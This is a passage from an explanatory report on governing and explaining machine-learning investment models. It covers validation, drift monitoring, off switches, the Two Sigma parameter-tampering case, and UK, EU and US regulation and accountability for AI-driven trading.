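| Timing | K1 would trade at the best times of day. | Costa's lawyers said that trading on several signals was a later ambition. K1 made at most one trade, in the morning. |
| Developers | Costa said they had worked on Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. | Tyndaris declined to comment. The founder of 42.cx, which built K1, said none of his advisers had. |

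The two sides also disagreed about how thoroughly Tyndaris had tested K1. Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, said K1 was never designed to set stop-losses. It produced signals about investors' mood, and Tyndaris decided how to act on them.

Investors can explain most of the loss on 14 February from the inflation figures, the stop-loss and the borrowing without knowing how K1 worked, though press coverage presented the case as a black-box problem. The main arguments were about what people had promised and which decisions they had kept for themselves. Before investing, VWM could have asked Tyndaris to rerun one day of its live testing. The rerun would have shown a single morning trade, and Li could have asked who had chosen the stop-loss.

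The managed account let Li follow K1 closely enough to complain about its trades, and VWM could demand a halt, but neither power could prevent a large loss within a day. The returns covered less than three months of trading, which was too short a period to show whether K1's forecasts were any good.

Simmons & Simmons recommends that managers write a document describing the AI model, its data, its testing and the level of human oversight, and use it as their main marketing material. The firm notes that a manager can explain in general terms how a system works without disclosing the technology. A sentence stating who set K1's stop-loss would have revealed no trading signal and would have removed one of the main points in dispute.

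The parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so the court never ruled on what Tyndaris had promised or how much human intervention K1 needed.

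## What risk committees and regulators must be shown

A firm's risk committee and its regulators can see more than any allocator can, including the code, the live parameters and the record of who changed them. They use this access mainly to check whether the firm controls its model. The fullest description of the necessary controls is in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued in April 2026. The guidance was written for banks, but the same controls suit asset managers.

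### Validation and approval

Model validation is testing by people independent of those who built the model. As the Federal Reserve describes it, validators assess whether the design is sound, compare the model's outputs with later outcomes, and keep monitoring the model once it is in use. They can examine the theory behind some models, but the Federal Reserve accepts that for others, interpretability measures or comparisons with alternative models may be more practical.

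A validator at the fund that holds the pump maker could train a readable model on the same data as the complex model and compare their forecasts. If the correlation is 0.9, the readable model accounts for 81% of the variation in the complex model's forecasts (0.9² = 0.81). The validator can then concentrate on the companies where the two models disagree most. If the pump maker is one of them, someone should check its data before the fund buys more.

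The guidance calls this kind of criticism "effective challenge". The people doing it need expertise, independence and enough standing in the firm to get changes made. A fund with four researchers may have no separate validation team, but it can hire an outsider, or use a colleague who did not work on the model and whose pay does not depend on its launch. A committee can check the validators' standing by asking for the last model they rejected or sent back. If there has never been one, the validators may have too little influence.

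Firms normally validate a model before first using it. If they can't wait, the Federal Reserve advises them to tell users about the model's limitations and to restrict or closely monitor its use. For example, a fund might limit a new model to 5% of its money until the validators finish.

Approving later changes is harder, because a fund that retrains every month changes thousands of parameters each time. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model. A workable answer is to approve the retraining procedure once and set tests that each new version must pass. For example, a retrained model might go live automatically if its forecasts have a correlation of at least 0.9 with the old version's and it would raise turnover by no more than a tenth. A version that fails needs a person's approval. New features, new data suppliers and changes to the training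 objective should always go back to the validators.

### Limits, drift and the off switch

A separate program should check the optimiser's output against position limits before any order leaves the firm. A limit inside the optimiser depends on the optimiser's own figures. At AXA Rosenberg, those figures were wrong, so an internal limit on factor risk would have let the oversized positions through.

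Setting a loss limit means deciding how many false alarms to accept. The active return of the pump maker's fund has an expected volatility of 4.5% a year, or about 0.28% a day (4.5% divided by the square root of 252 trading days). If a daily shortfall of three times that, or 0.85%, triggers a review, chance alone will trigger one about every three years under a normal distribution, and more often in real markets. A review is usually a better response than an automatic sale. The stop-loss on VWM's account, for example, sold hours before the market recovered.

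Monitoring for drift means looking for changes that could make a model unreliable. The simplest kind is a change in the model's inputs. Many firms, especially lenders, measure it with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The analyst sorts the training data into groups by the value of a feature. Here eᵢ is the share of companies in group i in the training data, and aᵢ is the share today. If growth in trading volume split the companies into five equal groups during training, each held 20% of them. If the groups now hold 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, the index is about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 needs an investigation, so 0.14 is worth watching.

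The other kind of drift is a weaker link between the features and later returns, and it takes much longer to detect. Suppose the correlation between a month's forecasts and the returns that follow averages 0.03, a respectable figure for a stock-picking model, with a month-to-month standard deviation of 0.10. If that average fell to zero, the fund would need about 44 months of results for the gap to reach two standard errors. A committee told that drift monitoring found nothing should ask which kind of drift the firm monitors.

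"Switching off the model" can also mean several things. Cancelling unfilled orders takes seconds and costs almost nothing, but the fund keeps its positions and their risk. Selling everything leaves clients in cash. The fund could also move to its benchmark. If 60% of a €1 billion fund's holdings differ from the benchmark, it must sell €600 million of shares and buy €600 million of others, which costs about €600,000 at 0.05% of the value traded, and more if it has to trade quickly. The firm should decide in advance which of these its off switch does, and whoever has authority to use it should not be paid based on the model's profits.

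### Records that can rebuild a trade

To rebuild a past trade, a firm needs everything that went into it:

| Record | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Data as received, with arrival times | Suppliers correct old figures, so a rerun uses numbers nobody had that day |
| Version of the code and of the software it relies on | A newer version can give a different answer |
| Trained parameters, settings and random seed | Retraining may produce a different model |
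| Forecasts, risk estimates, costs, limits and previous holdings | The forecast can be rebuilt but the weight cannot |
| Orders sent and prices obtained | A bad trade may be the fault of the model or of its execution |
| Approvals and overrides, with names, times and reasons | Nobody can tell which decisions the model made |

Storage costs are rarely a good excuse for not keeping a model's input data. Daily values of 200 features for 600 companies take up about 240 megabytes a year, although news text and satellite images need far more.

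The firm should also store a checksum for each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters even one digit. Each morning, a program can compare the checksum of the live parameters with that of the approved ones and block trading if they differ. The developers should not be able to edit the stored copies or the program.

Staff should write down the reason for an override before they know how it turned out, because a reason written a month later will probably fit the result. A committee can assess a reason such as "We halved the position because the company had announced a merger that the model's data did not include."

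### What a committee can judge without understanding the model

Most members of a risk committee could not follow the mathematics of a neural network, and they don't need to. The pump maker's fund might give its committee one page a month:

| Item | This month | Question for the committee to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the live model matched the approved one | 20 of 21 | What ran on the other day, and who allowed it? |
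| Largest active position | 1.8% (limit 2.0%) | How often has the limit stopped a trade? |
| Volatility of active return, forecast and actual | 4.5% and 4.3% | Does the match hold within industries too? |
| Loss against the benchmark in the worst scenario tested | 6.5% | Have we told clients it could be this large? |
| Overrides | 3 | Were the reasons written down at the time? |
| Unresolved validation findings | 4, the oldest from 14 months ago | Why has nobody fixed it? |
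| Last full test of the off switch | 7 months ago | How long did it take? |

The first line would have exposed the day an analyst reran the pump maker's model on an old data file. The sixth needs no technical knowledge either, and it may be the most useful, because leaving a known fault unfixed is a management failure.

The committee has to rely on the validators to judge whether the model's patterns are real, but it can cap how much money the model controls to limit the damage if that judgment is wrong.

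### Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a quantitative manager in New York with more than $150 billion under management, according to Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprints*. It kept the parameters of its live models in a database called celFS. By March 2019 it knew that some employees could change them freely, but it took more than four years to address this weakness in its controls.

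Two Sigma did not act until June 2022, after an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. Staff restored the values before the market opened. The firm then limited access to certain engineers and required everyone else to request changes in writing.

Between November 2021 and August 2023, a modeller at Two Sigma changed 14 live models without proper approval. In September 2025 the SEC named him as Jian Wu and sued him for fraud. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Wu told the firm his models made unique forecasts when his changes had caused them to largely copy other Two Sigma models.

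The parameters he changed controlled decorrelation, which removes from a new model's forecast whatever the firm's other models already predict. In a simplified version:

new model's contribution = its own forecast − d × the other models' forecast

Suppose the other models forecast 1.5% for the pump maker and the new one forecasts 1.6%. With d set to 1, the new model contributes only the 0.1-point difference, and the firm's combined forecast is 1.6%. If someone lowers d to 0.2, the contribution rises to 1.3 points and the combined forecast to 2.8%. The firm has then counted mostly the same forecast twice, and without other limits its position would be 75% larger.

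The new model would also seem to deserve credit for profits the other models would have made anyway. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, puts Wu's inflated year-end pay at about $23 million. Prosecutors also allege that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and that he made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm discovered what he had done. The firm dismissed him in 2024. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and no court had ruled on them.

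Returns did not reveal the changes to the models. Some clients earned about $165 million less than they would have without the changes, but others gained more than $400 million that the firm had not intended, so anyone looking at the total would have seen a profit. SHAP values would not have helped much either, because they could have faithfully described the altered models without giving a reader any reason to suspect that the firm had not approved them.

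The firm needed different controls for the different ways in which the changes got through:

| What happened | Why it worked | Control that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct changes to stored parameters | Staff with access needed nobody's approval | Daily comparison of live and approved parameters |
| Changes by written request | Wu knew that nobody would examine the substance | A reviewer who reruns the model with and without the change |
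| Misleading test data (alleged) | The modeller could choose the data | Validators who choose the data themselves |
| Later changes to hide earlier ones (alleged) | He could still get at the parameters | Removal of access at the first suspicion, and a log he could not edit |

A procedure alone is weak protection, as the written requests show. After such a request, the live parameters would match the approved ones, so a checksum would not detect a problem.

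The firm could also have detected the changes, however he made them, by checking the correlation between each model's contribution and the other models' forecasts every day. This check would not have required anyone to explain the forecasts. Across 600 companies, a correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.04 if the companies are independent. Real companies are not independent, but a jump from 0.1 to 0.9 would still be obvious within days.

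In January 2025 Two Sigma settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. The firm had already voluntarily repaid the $165 million, and it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties (SEC, 2025). The charges also covered a separate breach of whistleblower protection rules. Two Sigma could not offset the harm to some clients with the gains of others, because an adviser owes its duty to each client. The SEC faulted the firm for failing to address a known weakness and to supervise an employee, not for being unable to explain its trades.

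### Guidance written for banks

Much of the official writing on explaining models is for banks and insurers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, reviewed six sets of guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Only a couple mention explainability by name, but many of their other requirements depend on it. Boards must understand models well enough to challenge them, developers must document a model's theory, logic and limitations, and validators must judge whether it is conceptually sound. In the US guidance, business staff should also be able to question a model's assumptions when an output makes no sense.

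These requirements are hard to meet with complex models. A deep network may have more parameters than data points, and nobody can conclusively trace an output to particular combinations of inputs. The researchers cite work suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so readers may be unable to follow even a fully documented model.

A firm has to apply stricter controls to models with higher risk ratings, and complexity counts towards the rating, so the models that are hardest to explain face the strongest demands for explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this "somewhat ironic".

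Models bought from other companies are even harder to explain. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), about half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it. Japan's guidelines let validators of such models work from the best available information, while the United Arab Emirates' central bank says a firm must treat a third-party model it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose.

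Two of the six documents no longer apply. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its version of SR 11-7 and its handbook on model risk management (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The new guidance is much less demanding than the 2011 text, which, according to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated as if it were law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and gives boards of directors no specific tasks. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

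The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that it still covers other AI models. If a bank owned the pump maker's fund, the guidance would cover a stock-picking model built from decision trees, but not a language model doing the same job.

The OCC partly filled this gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. The OCC (2026) advises judging a system by what could go wrong and how much authority it has, rather than by how sophisticated it is. By that standard, a simple program that can place trades may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts reports.

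Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC's framework distinguishes a person who must approve each action from one who watches and can step in. The second arrangement works only if the person has time to act. If a fund's model sends 600 orders in a minute, nobody is supervising individual trades, regardless of the fund's policy. The framework sets no binding requirements.

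### Less explanation in return for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose letting firms use some models that do not meet the usual standard of explanation. The proposal is their own view, not the policy of the Bank for International Settlements.

A firm would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, by comparing the two in a variety of scenarios. It could then get a waiver if the complex model performed "unambiguously and significantly better", if the gap in explanation was limited, and if the model's use was not too risky. In return, it would have to accept safeguards such as:

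- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent outputs
- continuous monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight
- automatic circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions
- readiness to stop using the model quickly if it proves faulty

Models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold would face tighter restrictions. Supervisors might allow them only for certain kinds of risk, or set a minimum capital requirement that the model could not lower.

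The proposal suits lending better than investing. A bank that makes 100,000 loans a year can compare two models on a very large number of repayments and defaults. Suppose a fund's complex model beats a readable one by 0.5% a year, and the gap between their returns has a volatility of 2%. The fund would need 64 years of results to reach a t-statistic of 2. Few stock-picking models could pass a test of "unambiguously" better performance, except in simulations, which tend to overstate how well complex models perform.

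The safeguards are worth having with or without a waiver. Circuit breakers and rapid shutdown would have limited the harm at AXA Rosenberg once someone had found the error, but they would not have revealed it, because positions that are too large in calm markets may not trigger them.

### What US law requires of asset managers

No general US rule requires an investment adviser to explain why a model chose a security. The Investment Advisers Act makes the adviser a fiduciary, which means it must act in each client's interest with care and loyalty. That duty applies equally whether a person or a model makes the decision.

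The SEC's compliance rule requires an adviser to adopt written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, and to review them every year. The SEC applied this rule to Two Sigma, so an adviser may breach it if its policies ignore who can edit a live model. The record-keeping rule requires a memorandum of each order, which the adviser must generally keep for five years. The memorandum must identify the person at the firm who recommended the trade and the person who placed it. It is awkward to name the person who recommended the trade when the recommendation came from a model.

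In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest that arise when firms use predictive technology with investors. It withdrew them in June 2025, so advisers still work mainly under rules that predate machine learning.

Brokers apply most limits on orders. The SEC's market access rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to block orders that are clearly wrong or exceed preset credit limits. This protects the market from a runaway trading program. The rule would not have stopped Two Sigma's trades, which could be ordinary in size and still be wrong for the client.

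### EU and UK rules on algorithmic trading

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading are more detailed. They come from MiFID II, its main law on investment firms, and from a technical regulation called RTS 6. Trading is algorithmic if a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, and the FCA enforces them.

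Under RTS 6, a person chosen by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must record when it made a material change, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. It must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. Its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Every year, the firm must assess its systems and write a validation report. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, but RTS 6 does not require anyone to explain a forecast.

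These rules focus on orders. RTS 6 exempts an algorithm from its testing requirements if the algorithm only decides what to buy and a person executes the order by hand. At the pump maker's fund, the program that splits the €5 million order into small pieces gets more scrutiny under RTS 6 than the model that chose the shares.

The rules also apply mainly to investment firms. They generally don't cover managers of UCITS (the standard EU fund for the public) or alternative funds unless those managers are members of a trading venue. Most of these managers trade through brokers, who must apply the controls themselves. A company that manages separate accounts under a MiFID licence is an investment firm, so the same model could fall under different rules depending on whether it is used for a fund or a separate account.

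A UCITS manager must have a permanent risk management function, keep records good enough to reconstruct each order and transaction, and have "adequate knowledge and understanding" of the assets its funds hold. Alternative fund managers face similar rules.

For the pump maker, this means somebody must understand the company and its shares, including how easily the fund could sell them. It does not clearly require anybody to understand why the model forecast 1.5%. Reconstructing an order likewise requires its price, size and time, but rebuilding the decision behind it would require far more. A fund could therefore satisfy the wording of the record-keeping rule and still be unable to rerun its model.

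### Does the EU AI Act treat investment models as high-risk?

The text of the EU AI Act does not support the common claim that models that choose securities are high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU product laws, such as those on lifts or medical devices, or because its use is listed in Annex III.

Two entries in Annex III concern private finance. One covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning people, not companies. The other covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. Neither includes choosing shares, setting portfolio weights or executing orders. Even a model that estimated whether the pump maker would repay its bonds would fall outside the first entry, because the pump maker is a company.

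Some of the confusion may come from a clause on profiling. A system that profiles people is always high-risk if it is already on the Annex III list, but profiling does not put a system on the list. An automated service that sorts clients by risk tolerance is therefore not high-risk just because it profiles them. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the areas the list already covers and only where there is a comparable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so stock selection would be a poor fit.

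An asset manager can still have a high-risk system elsewhere in the firm, such as software that filters job applications. Its investment model may also fall under other EU laws. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Automatically assigning a client to a portfolio is closer to such a decision than buying shares for a fund, which is not a decision about any particular investor.

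### What securities regulators have said about AI

Regulators have mostly responded to AI by explaining how existing duties apply to it. In May 2024 ESMA issued a statement on the use of AI in retail investment services, which include managing portfolios for individual clients. ESMA holds a firm's management responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, and expects managers to understand how their firm uses AI. It also asks firms to record the data and algorithms they use and any later modifications. A firm that could rebuild the pump maker trade would already have most of these records.

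IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, issued guidance on AI for asset managers in 2021. It recommends that regulators require firms to put designated senior managers in charge of AI, test and monitor algorithms continuously, employ staff with the right skills, and oversee outside suppliers. It also covers data quality and disclosure to clients. IOSCO cannot enforce these recommendations, so their effect depends on national regulators. In a consultation report of March 2025, IOSCO listed problems with models and data, and dependence on a few suppliers, among the risks its members cited most often.

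Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, comes closest to asking for an explanation of the decision itself. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA examined explainability in greater depth where firms had to justify decisions to investors, clients or auditors, looking at what drove an application's results or how it behaved under different conditions. Rerunning the forecast for the pump maker with trading volume set to its average would provide useful evidence for such a review.

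In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all the financial institutions it regulates, including fund managers. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The stock-picking model would probably score highly on all three. The rating would affect which controls apply, such as explainability, human oversight and change management.

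Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission took a narrower approach in a November 2024 circular on generative AI language models. The circular makes senior management responsible for overseeing these models and treats their use for investment recommendations, advice or research for clients as high-risk. For those uses, a firm should validate the model, test whether small changes to a prompt alter the answer, and have a person check the output before it reaches a client. The circular doesn't cover a stock-picking model built from decision trees, but it could well cover a language model used to write clients an explanation of that model's trades. In that case, a person would have to check the explanation.

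## Whether a named person can answer for a position nobody can explain

Most financial regulators hold a firm's management responsible for what its models do. British regulators also make the firm name the senior manager responsible for each part of the business. If a model loses clients' money through a fault that someone should have caught, regulators can ask what the responsible manager did to prevent it, even though that manager may be unable to say why the model bought any particular share.

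### The UK's senior managers regime

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) has applied to banks since 2016 and to asset managers since December 2019. Regulators must approve a firm's most senior staff, and each has a Statement of Responsibilities listing what they are in charge of.

A senior manager is not automatically liable when the firm breaks a rule. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains, regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach or stop it continuing. They can also act under a code of conduct, which requires managers to take reasonable steps to control the business effectively. Under FCA guidance on the code, the regulator looks for "personal culpability" and considers whether the conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard.

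In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them could not get into their accounts. The regulator faulted Abarca for not doing enough to check whether the supplier was ready and for relying too easily on the supplier's assurances, not for failing to understand the software.

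The regime does not give any senior manager a dedicated responsibility for AI, and the regulators told Parliament they saw no need for it to. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs technology, and the chief risk officer. But it doubts that other senior managers could avoid responsibility by pointing to these two, since each must take reasonable steps over the AI used in their own area. Smaller asset managers often have neither post, so attention would fall on the chief executive or another director.

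If the fund in the pump maker example were British, the director in charge of investments would probably have to answer for approving the model. Whoever ran operations might have to answer for the late data file and the missing sign-off. At a firm like Two Sigma, where staff could edit live models, the regulator would want to know who was in charge of access. None of these people would need to explain the 1.5% forecast to answer the regulator's first questions.

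### What counts as reasonable steps for a model

The regime is worded so generally that a manager has to guess how much testing is enough. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need before they can answer for harm caused by AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the committee heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, and that worry about personal liability may have been slowing the use of AI.

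The law firm Linklaters (2026) objected that firms would in effect have to treat guidance as new rules, on top of the extensive ones they already had. The FCA maintained that its existing framework covered AI, and pointed to an update it had published in 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

Sheldon Mills, who led a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, took a middle position. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) describes his report, which the FCA published in July. No firm that contributed to the review wanted to change the principle of personal accountability, but many were working out how to keep complying as their systems became more autonomous. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show that they took reasonable steps.

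The Mills Review places AI systems on a spectrum of autonomy. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* lists five human roles, starting with an operator who uses AI as a tool and a collaborator who plans and acts alongside it. With more autonomous systems, people set boundaries, grant permissions and watch outcomes. The pump maker's fund is well along this spectrum, because people set the optimiser's limits and the computer chooses the trades. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that Mills considers the current framework a strong foundation but expects systems that act on a firm's behalf to put growing pressure on the senior managers regime.

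The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice. It draws on the regulator's supervision of firms, its discussions with them and its programmes for testing AI. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), lists the three main subjects as consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlights the warning about depending too heavily on outside suppliers, a risk that would have been familiar to TSB.

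Within a month, lawyers were complaining about the document. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, an opinion piece for Investment Week, objected that it sheds little light on what the regulator expects. The objection has some force, because examples of good and poor practice show the extremes, and managers' decisions usually fall between them. Having a validation team is plainly better than not having one, but knowing that does not help a director decide whether to approve a model whose validators could explain only 80% of the variation in its forecasts. Clarity may come from enforcement instead. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it detected at more than 200 firms.

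The FCA has been consistent about who is responsible. In November 2026 it followed up with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises the message as a reminder that a firm's obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the FCA's view is that a lack of explainability does not excuse a breach, even when another company supplied the model.

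WilmerHale also sees a risk of enforcement where senior management cannot explain how key AI tools "operate or are controlled". A director could probably meet that standard by describing the model's features, training, limits and off switch. Because the standard concerns the system rather than individual positions, a director who met it might still be unable to explain the pump maker position to a client.

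Addleshaw Goddard gives a harder example, in which a senior manager approves a tool for handling customers' cases after it did well in a pilot, despite advice that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly. In 95% of cases, customers get the same result as before, in two days instead of a month. In the other 5%, the tool fails badly. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter open under the present rules.

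Responsibility would probably be even more open to dispute at a fund. The manager in the example can count the failures, because somebody can look at each case and see what should have happened. But a share that falls after the model buys it may still have been a good purchase. A regulator would therefore have to judge the fund's manager mainly on the records of testing, limits and warnings from before the loss.

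### The case that accountability survives

Nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, yet an anaesthetist answers for choosing the drug, setting the dose, monitoring the patient and stopping in time. By the same argument, a senior manager can answer for choosing a model, testing it, limiting its positions and leaving it switched on.

The comparison works better for limits than for testing. Doctors have given anaesthetics to millions of patients and know roughly how often the drugs do harm, whereas a fund may need decades of returns to show that a model works. A limit is useful even before anyone knows whether the model works. If no active position can exceed 2% of the fund, a share that trails the benchmark by 40 percentage points makes the fund trail by at most about 0.8 points, whatever led the model to buy the share. The manager can therefore estimate the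 worst that one purchase could do without being able to predict the purchase. Many positions can also lose money together, which is harder to limit.

Paul O'Brien argues that nobody can verify a human manager's reasons either. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in some trials they used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed the switch at the time in only about 13% of these trials. Many who didn't notice explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing details found only in the wrong photograph.

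Choosing a face in a few seconds is very different from choosing a share after a week of research, but professional investors also have habits that they would be unlikely to give as reasons for a trade. In *Selling Fast and Buying Slow*, Klakow Akepanidtaworn and colleagues studied 783 institutional portfolios averaging $573 million each. The managers showed skill in buying, but their sales did worse than selling holdings at random would have. They were especially likely to sell holdings with extreme recent returns, good or bad. If a client had asked about one of those sales, the manager would presumably have talked about the company's prospects rather than its recent returns.

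This evidence is a good reason not to hold a model to a standard that no person meets, but a weaker reason to accept no explanation at all, because a stated reason is useful even when it is not the true cause. A stock-picker who tells a client "I bought it because trading volume is growing" has made a commitment, and the client can object if volume shrinks and the stock-picker keeps the shares. A person's mistakes are also usually limited to the companies that person has time to study, while an error in a model can affect 600 companies on the same morning.

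Finally, an investor who dislikes unexplained positions can withdraw, and a manager who expects withdrawals has a reason to keep the model under control. This gives clients more power than a patient or someone refused a loan has. However, a member of a workplace pension scheme may have little say in which managers it hires, and some hedge funds let investors out only a few times a year. Returns are also a poor guide to when to leave, so the right to withdraw protects clients much better when the manager gives them something else they can check.

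### The case that it becomes nominal

In his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument against holding people responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine learns from its surroundings and changes its own behaviour, Matthias argued, its makers and operators lose that ability. Blaming them would then be unfair, and there is nobody else to blame.

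A fund that retrains its model every month seems to fit this description. The usual reply is that the manager chose to use an unpredictable machine and can fairly be held responsible for that choice. Similarly, someone who lets an untrained dog off its lead near children is responsible if it bites one, even if nobody could have known which child it would bite.

The reply deals with blame, which is only part of what people want. In a 2021 paper, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished several responsibility gaps, including who is culpable, whether anybody can explain a decision to the people it affects or to the public, and whether the people involved feel obliged to prevent harm. The senior managers regime can close the culpability gap by naming a director in advance. It may also strengthen the sense of obligation, since a director who could be fined has a reason to take care.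 But it cannot supply an explanation, so a client might see the right person punished and never learn why the fund held the position.

Holding a named person responsible also risks punishing the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Elish's examples include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its airspeed sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft. Public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had shaped both their training and the situation they faced.

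In a fund, the person most likely to be blamed for a failure they had little control over is a junior trader who clicks "approve" on a list of orders each morning. The British regime offers some protection by directing attention to senior managers, who decide whether that trader has the time and information to do the job. But a senior manager can be blamed in the same way. A small firm may rent a closed model from a supplier whose staff know much more about the model's faults than the director who signed the contract. If the model fails, the regulator has clear authority over the director and perhaps none over the supplier. Addleshaw Goddard accepts that detailed checks on such a model may not be realistic.

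A director in that position could still have chosen not to rent the model. The strength of this answer depends on whether the director could realistically have refused.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. The evidence suggested that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably tell one from the other. Green argues that requiring oversight can therefore do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets the officials who bought it shift responsibility to whoever operates it.

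Green writes about governments, where mistakes can deprive people of their freedom or their benefits. Some of the argument is weaker for funds, because investors usually agree to take risks in return for a profit, and money can compensate for a financial loss. But the claim about human abilities still applies, and so does the remedy. Green would make an agency show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm. At a fund, the senior manager would need to test the firm's reviewers to find out how well they catch errors.

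### What happens when people overrule models

Funds rarely publish records of when professionals overrule investment models, so nobody outside the industry knows how often it happens. There is more evidence about private investors. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues worked with a large German broker that offered unbiased, computer-generated portfolio advice to about 8,000 of its customers. Only about 5% accepted, and they hardly followed the advice, so their portfolios improved much less than they would have if they had followed it.

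Joel Greenblatt, an American fund manager, reported a comparison that is closer to overriding a model. Greenblatt's firm ranked shares by a formula based on price and profitability. Some clients let the firm buy the shares automatically, and others chose for themselves from the formula's list and decided when to trade. Over two years from May 2009, the results were:

| Account | Return over two years |
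|---|---|
| Formula applied automatically | 84.1% |
| Clients chose from the formula's list | 59.4% |
| S&P 500 index | 62.7% |

Greenblatt found that clients had avoided companies with bad news, including some of the biggest winners, and had sold after periods of poor performance. This is suggestive, but the clients chose their own type of account, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The period also began soon after the market hit its low in the financial crisis, so anyone who held cash out of caution would have fallen behind, though the same caution might have helped two years earlier.

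People seem especially ready to drop a model after watching it fail. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, participants chose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and relying on a human's. Those who had seen the model perform chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the human. A portfolio manager watching a model lose money is in a similar position, so overrides made during a losing run deserve extra suspicion.

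But overrides can help. Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust a computer's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help and small ones often did harm, probably because staff made large changes when they knew something important, such as a coming promotion, and small ones out of habit. Downward adjustments were also more likely to help than upward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

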